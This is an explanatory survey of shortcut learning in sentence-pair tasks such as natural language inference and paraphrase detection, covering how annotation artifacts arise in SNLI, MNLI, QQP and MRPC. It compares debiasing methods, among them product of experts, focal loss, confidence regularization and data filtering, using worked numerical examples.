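# Comparing debiasing methods on in-distribution, stress, out-of-distribution and transfer tests

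## Sentence-pair tasks, their datasets and the shortcuts in them

A language model trained on a dataset often learns shortcuts along with the task. Shortcuts are surface features that predict the label in that dataset but are not part of the task, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in examples of one class. Researchers also call this dataset bias, which does not refer to social prejudice. Debiasing methods aim to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts by changing the training data, the training objective or the model itself. Researchers evaluate these methods by testing the trained model on several kinds of data, and the results often disagree. Most comparisons use two sentence-pair classification tasks, natural language inference and paraphrase detection.

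In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, then one of the strongest language models, on a large inference dataset, MNLI. (Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on labelled examples of one task.) BERT chose the right label for 84.1% of the MNLI pairs it had not seen in training. They then tested the same model on HANS, a set they built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong label for half the pairs. BERT's accuracy over all of HANS was about 55%, where guessing gets 50%.

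The suspected shortcut is word overlap, where a model answers that the second sentence follows from the first whenever every word of the second also occurs in the first. This rule gives the right label for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". BERT scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the sentence type, on shortcut-consistent examples, where the rule gives the right label. It scored between 4% and 16% on shortcut-conflicting examples, where the rule gives the wrong label, and got essentially none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

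McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS to check whether it is just hard. Crowd workers got 76% and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it did not (77%). So the sentences are harder than usual, but people's errors probably did not come from the overlap rule.

### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and usually labels the pair as entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it could be either). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." With that premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies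 are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

Labels follow what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is a looser standard than logic. They also depend on what the two sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both concern the same boat. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph. The line between neutral and contradiction is also often blurry, so HANS merges the two into one label, non-entailment.

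In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora, the question-and-answer website, wants a single page for each distinct question and has released a dataset for the task. Its announcement, reposted as Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, gives a typical positive pair, in which one user asks for the most populous state in the USA and another types "Which state in the United States has the most people?" *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives a negative pair that is easy to get wrong: "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

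### Four datasets and who made them

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), built by Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. The premises are existing captions of Flickr photographs, and about 2,500 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions for it, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, the three classes are the same size. Four other workers independently labelled about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases, and all five agreed in 58%. Most training pairs have only their author's intended label.

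Captions describe visible scenes, so words about time, belief or possibility rarely occur in SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces MultiNLI (MNLI), which was collected in much the same way but takes its premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and travel guides. As in SNLI, the annotators (387 of them) wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the classes are roughly equal in size. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, and the 392,702 training pairs cover only five of the genres. The test set has a matched part from those five genres and a mismatched part from the other five. The mismatched part tests models on premises from new genres, but its hypotheses still come from workers who followed the same sort of instructions.

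The Quora Question Pairs dataset (QQP) holds over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled as duplicate or not. Users typed the questions on the site rather than writing them for the dataset. Quora's first sample of pairs contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Quora warned in its announcement that the resulting mix does not represent what people ask on the site. Most researchers use the version in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks. Its training set has 364,000 pairs, 63% of them non-duplicates.

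MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, is older and much smaller. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started from millions of sentence pairs in clusters of news articles about the same events. They kept only pairs of similar length that shared at least three words. A classifier then picked out likely paraphrases, with its threshold set loosely to include near misses. Two people judged each of the final 5,801 pairs, and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 3,900 pairs (67%) as equivalent. The first two agreed 84% of the time, using a standard that deliberately allowed small differences in content because a strict one would have left little except near-copies.

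### How the shortcuts got in

A worker who has to write three sentences for every caption, and who earns more by writing faster, falls into habits. That is the explanation Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, propose for the patterns they found in SNLI and MNLI. They measured how strongly each word goes with each label by its pointwise mutual information,

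PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ],

which is zero when word and class are independent and positive when the word turns up in that class more often than chance would have it. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" lean towards contradiction, since the quickest way to write something false is to negate something true. Williams and colleagues saw the same thing in MNLI, where 48% of the development pairs with a negation are contradictions, against the third or so one would expect. Entailed hypotheses favour general words like "animal" and "instrument" in place of "dog" and "guitar". Neutral ones tend to add a cause or a purpose. Even "cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

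Some of these shortcuts may come from the instructions given to annotators. The example about the two dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick, all of which became clues to the label in the finished corpus.

The five words that best predict contradiction in SNLI each appear in about 3% of contradictions or fewer, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues. Hypothesis length is another clue. Roughly half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

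Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypothesis alone. If hypotheses held no clues to the label, this hypothesis-only model should do no better than always giving the most frequent label, which scores 34% to 35% on these datasets. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MNLI and 52.3% on mismatched MNLI. The small gap between the MNLI scores fits the idea that the clues come from the way workers wrote, which did not change with genre.

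Two other studies reached the same conclusion in the same year. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used a simple naive Bayes classifier and found that hypotheses in SNLI predict their labels. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. The close agreement among three different classifiers suggests that the signal comes from the data rather than from one model.

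Poliak and colleagues tested their hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most frequent label on six. Relative to that baseline, the gain was largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two in which people wrote hypotheses to order. Writing to order cannot be the only cause, though, since the model also scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most frequent label, on a dataset that other researchers had converted automatically from a different language task. Poliak and colleagues draw no general rule about which ways of building a dataset are safe. They acknowledge that a model may mark a hypothesis as false because it is implausible in itself, which may be a legitimate use of world knowledge. That explanation is hard to sustain for SNLI and MNLI, because the word lists include "nobody", and a sentence with that word is no less plausible than others.

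A clue in the data is harmful only if models use it. To see whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. ESIM, a strong inference model of the time that receives both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part. Despite this large drop, its score on the hard part was still about twice that of guessing, so ESIM had learned something about how premise and hypothesis relate. The hard part may also be difficult for other reasons, and the split cannot separate these causes.

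Gururangan and colleagues doubt that deleting the easy examples from the training set solves the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for those labels. The shortcut comes from the proportions of the examples, not from errors in individual ones. Collecting better data from the start is also difficult. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tested new procedures for collecting pairs and found that hypothesis-only models did worse on the results, but acknowledged that the new data may simply be of lower quality. Writing pairs carefully by hand can avoid the problem on a small scale. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,100 diagnostic pairs for GLUE, using each sentence pair in both directions, and hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on them.

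A hypothesis-only model cannot learn the word-overlap shortcut, because computing overlap takes both sentences. The shortcut seems to have a similar origin, though. If a worker makes an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the caption, every remaining word is in the premise. This is true of 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI and only 0.2% of the others. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fit the rule that such hypotheses are entailed and 261 that break it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut and keeping the first. Both groups together make up about 0.6% of the training data, so a model can get all 261 exceptions wrong and lose almost no accuracy.

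Word overlap became a shortcut in QQP because of how the pairs were chosen. Related questions on the same topic seldom use exactly the same words, so the negatives Quora added have low overlap. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs with identical words in the dataset, and 80% of those are paraphrases. They fine-tuned a BERT model on QQP, and it scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS, their set of reordered questions with high overlap.

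QQP has another shortcut that does not depend on the text of the questions. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) reports that how often a question occurs in the dataset, and how many other questions are paired with both members of a pair, help predict the label. Competitors in a public contest on the data used these counts heavily. The study found selection effects in four of the six sentence-matching datasets it examined.

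MRPC is less lopsided because Dolan and Brockett filtered its pairs for word overlap, so the average pair shares a large part of its words whatever the label. Non-paraphrases still overlap less than paraphrases, according to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022), so overlap is a clue to the label here too. Dolan and Brockett acknowledge that the filter excluded paraphrases with no words in common.

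### Scores, floors and the four kinds of test

Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model labels correctly. F1 concerns one class, here the paraphrases, and combines precision P (what share of the pairs the model marks as paraphrases really are) with recall R (what share of the real paraphrases it marks):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Papers report both accuracy and F1 on QQP and MRPC because the classes are unequal in size. Either score means little without a trivial classifier's score for comparison. On MRPC, always answering "paraphrase" gives an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 0.80 (precision 0.67, recall 1). On QQP, where 37% of pairs are positive, always answering "duplicate" gives an accuracy of 37% and an F1 of 0.54, while always answering "not a duplicate" gives an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of zero.

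Accuracy and F1 on QQP are easy to confuse. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) lists BERT's scores on the GLUE test set as 89.2 for accuracy and 71.2 for F1, and notes that other papers seem to have published one or the other without saying which. One model can get both scores only if duplicates make up less than about a quarter of the test pairs, a clearly lower share than in training. Wang and colleagues mention that the label mix differs between the training and test sets. From here on, differences between scores are in points, where one point is one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of F1.

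Studies of debiasing methods compare the debiased model with a baseline, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, on up to four kinds of test. An in-distribution (ID) test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A stress test uses examples that researchers have altered or selected by rule to be hard. Examples include the hard part of SNLI and a set that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues made by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers their word overlap with the premises without changing the label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) challenge set is a separately built collection on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. A transfer test runs the trained model, without retraining, on another dataset for the same task.

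| Kind of test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | How well does the model label new pairs from the source it trained on? | BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scores 84.1% on held-out MNLI pairs |
| Stress test | Do its answers stay right when a rule makes the pairs harder? | MNLI hypotheses with "and true is true" at the end |
| OOD challenge set | Is it right where a known shortcut is wrong? | The same BERT scores 4% to 16% on the shortcut-conflicting parts of HANS |
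| Transfer | How well does it do the same task on someone else's data? | ESIM, trained on MNLI, scores 72.3% on matched MNLI and 60.7% on SNLI |

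## How debiasing methods change training

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every training pair alike. For each pair the model computes a score z_k (a logit) for every label k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The loss on the pair is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the right label. Each training step changes the model slightly to lower this loss. The gradient pushes the right label's logit up with strength 1 − p_y and each wrong label's logit down with strength p_k. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the push on that label's logit has strength 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing more from the pair.

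Debiasing methods change the loss, the model's internal representations, the inputs or the training set. Two NLI pairs help to compare them. In the "judge" pair, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and the word-overlap shortcut gives the right label. In the "care" pair, the premise "I don't care" contradicts "I care", and the shortcut gives the wrong label. Suppose that partway through training, the main model assigns probability 0.5 to the right label and 0.25 to each of the other two on both pairs. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the gradient on the right label's logit then has size 0.5 for both pairs.

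### Where the biased model comes from

Most debiasing methods first train a biased model, a deliberately limited classifier that should be able to solve the task only through shortcuts. Its output, b_k for label k, indicates which training pairs a shortcut can solve. Suppose that in the example its only input is the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. That share is 100% in both pairs, so the model gives both the same output, 0.8 for entailment and 0.1 each for neutral and contradiction. The output for the correct label, b_y, is therefore 0.8 for the judge pair and 0.1 for the care pair.

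The direct way to build a biased model is to identify a shortcut and train a classifier only on the features that capture it. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, used a few hand-made features of word overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, compared a hypothesis-only BERT, a classifier that sees the words of both sentences without their order, and one with hand-made features for overlap, negation and length.

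All of these methods require someone to have already found the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of that search. The model proposes shortcuts as boolean expressions, which are rules that are either true or false of a given text. The method then checks that the trained classifier causally relies on a proposed shortcut before any debiasing starts.

Other biased models can be built without identifying a shortcut in advance. These methods rely on the assumption that models learn shortcuts first, or that weak models learn only shortcuts. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the first assumption by planting a shortcut. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI pairs and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in fine-tuning, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs where the digit gave the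 right label and close to 0% where it gave the wrong one. They therefore create a biased model by training a copy of the main model on a small random sample, then use its predictions on the rest of the training set. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of the copy's top probabilities were near 0.4, too low to be useful. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced confident predictions.

Victor Sanh and colleagues limited the biased model's size instead of its training. The usual choice is BERT-Tiny, which has two layers. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) avoided a separate network. They put a small classifier on top of the third of the main model's twelve layers, because BERT's lower layers mostly encode words and syntax, and trained it together with the main model.

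A weak model can also be right for good reasons. He and colleagues point out that a classifier that ignores word order still captures roughly what the sentences are about, so some of its correct answers are based on their meaning. In one example from Ghaddar and colleagues, the biased model gave contradiction a probability of 0.77 for "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition", which contradict each other without any obvious surface clue. A debiasing loss would then have reduced a useful example's influence on training. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore give a pair less weight in the biased model's training while the main model's probability for the correct label is below 0.5. After that change, the biased model's probability of contradiction for this pair fell to about zero.

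### Losses that use the biased model

Reweighting is the simplest use of b. It multiplies the loss on each pair by one minus the probability that the biased model gives the right label:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y.

The judge pair gets a weight of 0.2 and the care pair 0.9, so the pushes become 0.10 and 0.45. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a case where reweighting fails. They started each MNLI hypothesis with a token for a label that was correct only 3% of the time, which in effect rules out one of the three labels. The biased model then gives the right label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every pair, so every weight is about the same and reweighting changes almost nothing. Reweighting needs at least some pairs on which the biased model clearly fails.

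Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds an exponent:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ = 2 throughout, which makes the weights 0.04 and 0.81, so the judge pair has almost no effect on training.

Product of experts combines the two models' outputs before computing the loss:

q_k = p_k · b_k / Σ_j p_j · b_j, with L = −log q_y.

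Training updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time. For the judge pair, the product for entailment is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for each of the other labels it is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The three products add up to 0.45, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. The biased model's output is a constant, so the gradient has the same form as before, with q in place of p. The push on the right label's logit is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, down from 0.5.

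For the care pair, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for contradiction, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for entailment and 0.025 for neutral. They sum to 0.275, so the combined probability of contradiction is about 0.18, and the push toward contradiction grows from 0.5 to 0.82. Reweighting can never increase the push, because its weights do not exceed 1. The downward push on entailment, the label the shortcut suggests, grows from 0.25 to 0.73, while the push on neutral falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Product of experts therefore moves the main model away from the shortcut's answer in particular, while reweighting only makes the whole pair count for less.

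If the biased model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, q equals p and training is unchanged. If the biased model gives the right label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Split an example into the shortcut s and everything else, r. If s and r are independent once the label c is fixed, then

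p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) · p(c | s) / p(c).

The biased model supplies p(c | s), and fitting the product to the data should leave the main model with p(c | r), the part that does not depend on the shortcut. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(c), which is harmless on MNLI because its three classes are equally common. On QQP, where 63% of the training pairs are non-duplicates, the main model would learn to make up for the missing division and so overstate the odds of "duplicate" by a factor of about 0.63 / 0.37, or 1.7.

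The independence assumption is the weaker point. Clark and colleagues tested it by adding two tokens to each hypothesis. The first token usually matched the label, and the end token, which the biased model did not see, showed whether the first could be trusted. When the end token marked the first as random, the main model should have ignored the first token and given the label it indicated about 33% on average, but it gave 22.5%. The main model had learned to subtract the biased model's expected error so that the product would be correct, and it still did so at test time, when the biased model was removed. Product of experts can therefore leave a model biased against the label a shortcut indicates.

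Learned-mixin, also from Clark and colleagues, lets training decide how much the biased model counts for each example:

q_k ∝ p_k · b_k^g(x), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here h is the main model's last hidden vector for the example and w is a learned vector. The logarithm keeps g positive, so the model cannot reverse the shortcut. The formula reduces to product of experts when g = 1 and to ordinary training when g = 0. In the two-token experiment, g went to 0.00 when the first token was random and to about 1.9 when it was not, and the overcorrection disappeared.

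This freedom creates another problem, because the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero everywhere. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on some datasets. Their learned-mixin +H method adds a penalty on the entropy of the biased part, softmax(g(x) · log b). Entropy is highest when probabilities are equal, as they are when g is zero, so the penalty pushes g away from zero. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test sets because they had no other data without the shortcut, which they call an important caveat. Ghaddar and colleagues did the same with their thresholds, so even a method that needs no description of the shortcut may have settings tuned on a test set built around that shortcut.

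DRiFt, the method of He and colleagues, comes from the idea of fitting a residual. It first trains the biased model, freezes it, and then trains a second model whose logits are added to the frozen ones. The second model has to supply only what the first one lacks. Adding logits before a softmax is the same as multiplying probabilities after it, so with cross-entropy DRiFt is product of experts under another name. He and colleagues' derivation shows what the loss adds to ordinary training. Training maximises log p_y plus an extra term,

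R = −log Σ_k p_k · b_k,

which is larger the less the two models' distributions overlap. The sum is the 0.45 and 0.275 computed above, so R is 0.80 for the judge pair and 1.29 for the care pair. He and colleagues assume that the shortcut's link to the label changes at test time while the way the label shows up in the rest of the example stays the same.

Confidence regularization, from Utama and colleagues' *Mind the Trade-off*, avoids discarding any pair. It begins with a teacher, a copy of the main model after ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The method flattens the teacher's output t according to b_y and trains the main model to match the result:

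s_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y), with L = −Σ_k s_k · log p_k.

Suppose the teacher gives the right label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. For the judge pair, the exponent is 0.2, so the target for entailment drops to 0.47 and each other label gets 0.26. For the care pair, the exponent is 0.9, so the target for the right label only drops to 0.87. The main model still learns that entailment is the best answer for the judge pair, but without much confidence. The method has no settings to tune, but it depends on the teacher, because the right label enters the loss only through b_y and the teacher's own training. If the teacher relied on the shortcut for the care pair, where b_y is low, its wrong answer would pass through almost unchanged and the main model would learn to copy it.

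The table gives the push on the right label's logit under each loss, with the main model at 0.5.

| Loss | Judge pair (shortcut right) | Care pair (shortcut wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reweighting | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Product of experts, DRiFt | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Learned-mixin, if g = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Confidence regularization, teacher at 0.9 | −0.03 | 0.37 |

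The negative number means that the main model, at 0.5, is already slightly more confident than its target of 0.47.

Researchers have extended these losses in two ways. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues handle several shortcuts at once by multiplying in the outputs of several biased models, or by averaging those outputs for the focal loss. Utama and colleagues, in their work on unknown biases, weaken the biased model as training goes on, so that down-weighting removes less of the training signal. They raise its probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to a chosen minimum, then rescale them to add up to 1. At a power of 0.5, the judge pair's 0.8 becomes 0.59, and at 0 it would become one third, which brings back ordinary training. They warn that a low minimum lets the model use the shortcut again.

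Product of experts remains a standard choice for debiasing. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) includes two versions among the methods it studies, one with a hypothesis-only biased model and one with a weak biased model. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) applies the method to SNLI with an adjustable strength λ and chooses λ = 1.5.

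### Changing representations and attention

If a model's internal representation encodes the shortcut, one could try to erase it. In 2019, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues trained an NLI model adversarially to remove the features that let a hypothesis-only classifier succeed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object that those features may include information the task needs. According to He and colleagues, the features themselves are harmless and only their relation to the label is misleading. The word "not", for example, is part of what a sentence means. Later methods therefore try to separate or rebalance features without deleting any.

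Kernel whitening transforms the single vector in which BERT summarises each sentence pair, so that the vector's entries are no longer correlated. In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts are harmful because some entries carry the real relation between the sentences, others carry irrelevant features such as word overlap, and the two are correlated across the training set, so a classifier cannot tell them apart.

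A plain linear transformation removes only linear correlations, so Gao and colleagues first map each vector x into a new space using its similarities to a set S of reference vectors:

φ(x) = G_xS · G_S^(−1/2).

G_xS holds the similarities between x and each reference vector, and G_S the similarities among the reference vectors. This is the Nyström approximation, a cheap stand-in for comparing every example with every other. A training batch has only 32 examples, too few to serve as references, so the method keeps a running store of vectors from earlier batches and adds them. It then looks for example weights w_i that make the remaining correlations in the batch as small as possible, and trains on

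L = Σ_i w_i · CE(φ(x_i), y_i),

where CE is the cross-entropy.

The method needs neither a biased model nor a description of the shortcut. Its justification rests on the assumption that the label depends only on the task-related entries, so the irrelevant ones stop predicting it once the correlation is gone. If the model has not learned good task-related features yet, the overlap entry still predicts the label, and the procedure does not identify it as the one to avoid.

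*Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The method freezes all the model's weights, learns a score for each one, and treats weights that score below a threshold as zero. The result is a mask, a list of which weights to switch off. The method learns the scores using the focal loss and a weak biased model, either BERT-Tiny or a copy trained on 2,000 MNLI examples. The same search with ordinary cross-entropy did not have the same debiasing effect, so the loss matters as well as the pruning.

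A mask takes little storage, and a user can apply or remove it at will. The method assumes that particular weights carry the shortcut. Meissner and colleagues found that their masks removed more weights in the early layers and in the attention modules, which is consistent with this assumption but doesn't prove it. Which shortcut a mask removes depends on the biased model used to train it. Weak biased models did not help on entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, but a hypothesis-only model did, so knowing the shortcut is still useful with masks.

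READ intervenes in attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each word's representation draws on every other word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, reason that a loss on the final output reaches the attention layers only indirectly. As in Ghaddar and colleagues' system, the biased and main models share most of their weights and train together, but each computes its own attention. During training the main model uses a mixture of the two,

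a_mix = (1 − α) · a_main + α · a_biased, with α = 0.1,

and its predictions also go through product of experts. At test time the main model uses a_main alone. Since the biased attention already supplies the shortcut patterns during training, the main attention should learn the rest.

READ adds the main and biased attention because multiplying them made training unstable. For example, suppose there are two words, the biased attention on the first is 10^−8, and the product needs to be 10^−6. The main attention on that word would have to be 0.99, even though 10^−8 and 10^−6 are both practically zero. READ does not require the shortcut to be named, and its biased model can be as large as the main one, whereas the usual assumption is that a biased model has to be weak.

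Some newer methods in this family address shortcuts based on concepts rather than on words or overlap. *CURE* (2025) adjusts how much a text classifier can rely on such a concept, so that the classifier can use the shortcut when test data resemble the training data and suppress it otherwise. Its tests include film reviews, but it is less clear how well it would work on sentence pairs.

### Training on corrupted inputs

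The hypothesis-only experiments suggest another approach. If a model can label a pair without seeing the premise, one can train it to be unsure whenever the premise is missing. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *FairFlow*, generalise this to several kinds of corruption. Some change the text:

- removing the premise, or removing the hypothesis;
- removing a random half of the words of each sentence;
- shuffling the words.

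Others leave the text intact and restrict the model's computation. One uses only the first two layers, and another sets 90% of the values in the final representation to zero.

Each corruption removes information the task requires, so the model should give each label a probability of one third. Without its premise, the care pair is only "I care", with nothing to judge it against. Shuffling keeps the same words, so word overlap still suggests entailment, but it removes the word order that distinguishes "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor".

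FairFlow could have added a penalty for confident answers on corrupted inputs, but it uses a contrastive loss, which compares examples with one another. A batch of n intact pairs yields n corrupted versions. The method adds one dummy example with a fixed uniform output, which makes 2n + 1 examples in all, and sorts them into four groups: entailment, neutral, contradiction and corrupted. With z_i the output vector of example i, G(i) the other examples in its group and τ a scaling constant, the loss is

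L_debias = −Σ_i (1 / |G(i)|) · Σ_{j in G(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ].

L_debias falls when outputs within a group resemble each other and differ from those of other groups. The dummy example anchors the corrupted group's outputs at the uniform distribution, and the outputs for intact pairs move away from it. The full objective is the cross-entropy on intact pairs plus 0.1 times L_debias.

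Earlier methods use a biased model to estimate how much each training pair depends on a shortcut, and adjust the pair's influence accordingly. FairFlow has no biased-model term b in its loss. It leaves the weights of intact pairs unchanged and adds a separate training objective for corrupted ones. Cheng and Amiri also built variants that use the corrupted pairs as the biased model in product of experts or the focal loss.

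Nobody has to name the shortcut, but choosing the corruptions still requires assumptions about what the task needs. Cheng and Amiri acknowledge that in some tasks one part of the input is enough for a correct answer, and argue that training a model to be undecided in those cases still reduces the risk of biased predictions. The two-layer version is the hardest to justify in NLI, because the text is complete and some pairs are easy, yet the model is supposed to be unsure merely because only two layers processed the pair.

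### Changing the training data

Every method described so far leaves the dataset unchanged. The alternative is to change the data and train in the ordinary way. He and colleagues tried the crudest version as a baseline, deleting every training pair that the biased model gets right. Deletion can create new shortcuts, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, deal with this by measuring the clues again and again while they build the dataset. For each simple feature x and label l they compute

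z(x, l) = (p̂(l | x) − p_0) / √(p_0 (1 − p_0) / n),

where p̂(l | x) is the share of the n pairs with the feature that have the label, and p_0 = 1/3 is the share one would expect if the feature carried no information. The statistic grows with the size of the lean and with the amount of evidence for it. If 48% of 900 pairs with some word are contradictions, z is 9.3. With 100 such pairs, the same 48% gives 3.1.

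Z-filtering takes candidate pairs in batches. Before each batch, it computes z over the pairs accepted so far and lists the features with the highest values for each label. It then rejects any new pair that has a feature listed for its own label. If "no" starts to become a clue for neutral, z will rise for that combination, and once it is listed, later neutral pairs with "no" will be rejected.

Filtering alone shrinks the dataset, so Wu and colleagues also generate new pairs. They fine-tune GPT-2, a text-generating model, to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis that fits both. Its hypotheses often did not match their labels, so they also train it on real pairs with false labels, making the hypothesis less likely by adding the loss −log(1 − p) for each word, where p is the word's predicted probability. They then discard generated pairs whose label gets a low probability from a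 separate NLI model.

The generator had also learned the shortcuts. About 85% of the pairs it wrote after training on SNLI failed Wu and colleagues' filter. So they fine-tuned it further on the pairs in the original dataset that pass the filter, and trained it to avoid pairs like those that fail, penalising only the words responsible for the listed features.

They then build the final training set in three ways. The first keeps the whole original dataset and adds generated pairs that do not strengthen its existing clues. The second filters the original and generated pairs separately, then merges them. The third filters the original, then adds only generated pairs that fit with what is left. For SNLI, the resulting training sets contain between about 928,000 and 1.14 million pairs, compared with 549,367 in the original.

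This method needs the most detailed advance knowledge, because someone has to list the features. Wu and colleagues chose single words and two-word phrases, hypothesis length and its ratio to premise length, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. Those predictions also catch combinations of words that nobody listed. The method assumes that no feature on the list should predict the label at all. That seems reasonable for a word like "nobody", but it is a stricter assumption for word overlap, because a hypothesis that repeats part of its premise often does follow from it, in any text. The result is an ordinary dataset, so anyone can combine it with another method, as Wu and colleagues did with product of experts.

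Curriculum debiasing changes only the order in which the model sees the examples and how often it sees them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Debiasing*, designed it for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most of the model and trains a small set of weights, often under 1% of the total. Common forms are adapters, which insert small extra modules, and LoRA, which adds compact updates to existing weight matrices. Lee and colleagues found that models trained this way learned shortcut-consistent MNLI examples about as fast as with full fine-tuning but learned shortcut-conflicting ones much more slowly, so restricting the number of trainable weights increased reliance on the shortcut.

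Their method scores each example by b_y, taken from BERT-Tiny, and draws it in training stage t of T with probability

P = α · b_y^S, with S = β − 2t/T,

where α and β are settings. If β is 1, S falls from 1 to −1. At the start the judge pair is eight times as likely to appear as the care pair. Halfway through, S is zero and they are equally likely. At the end the care pair is eight times as likely.

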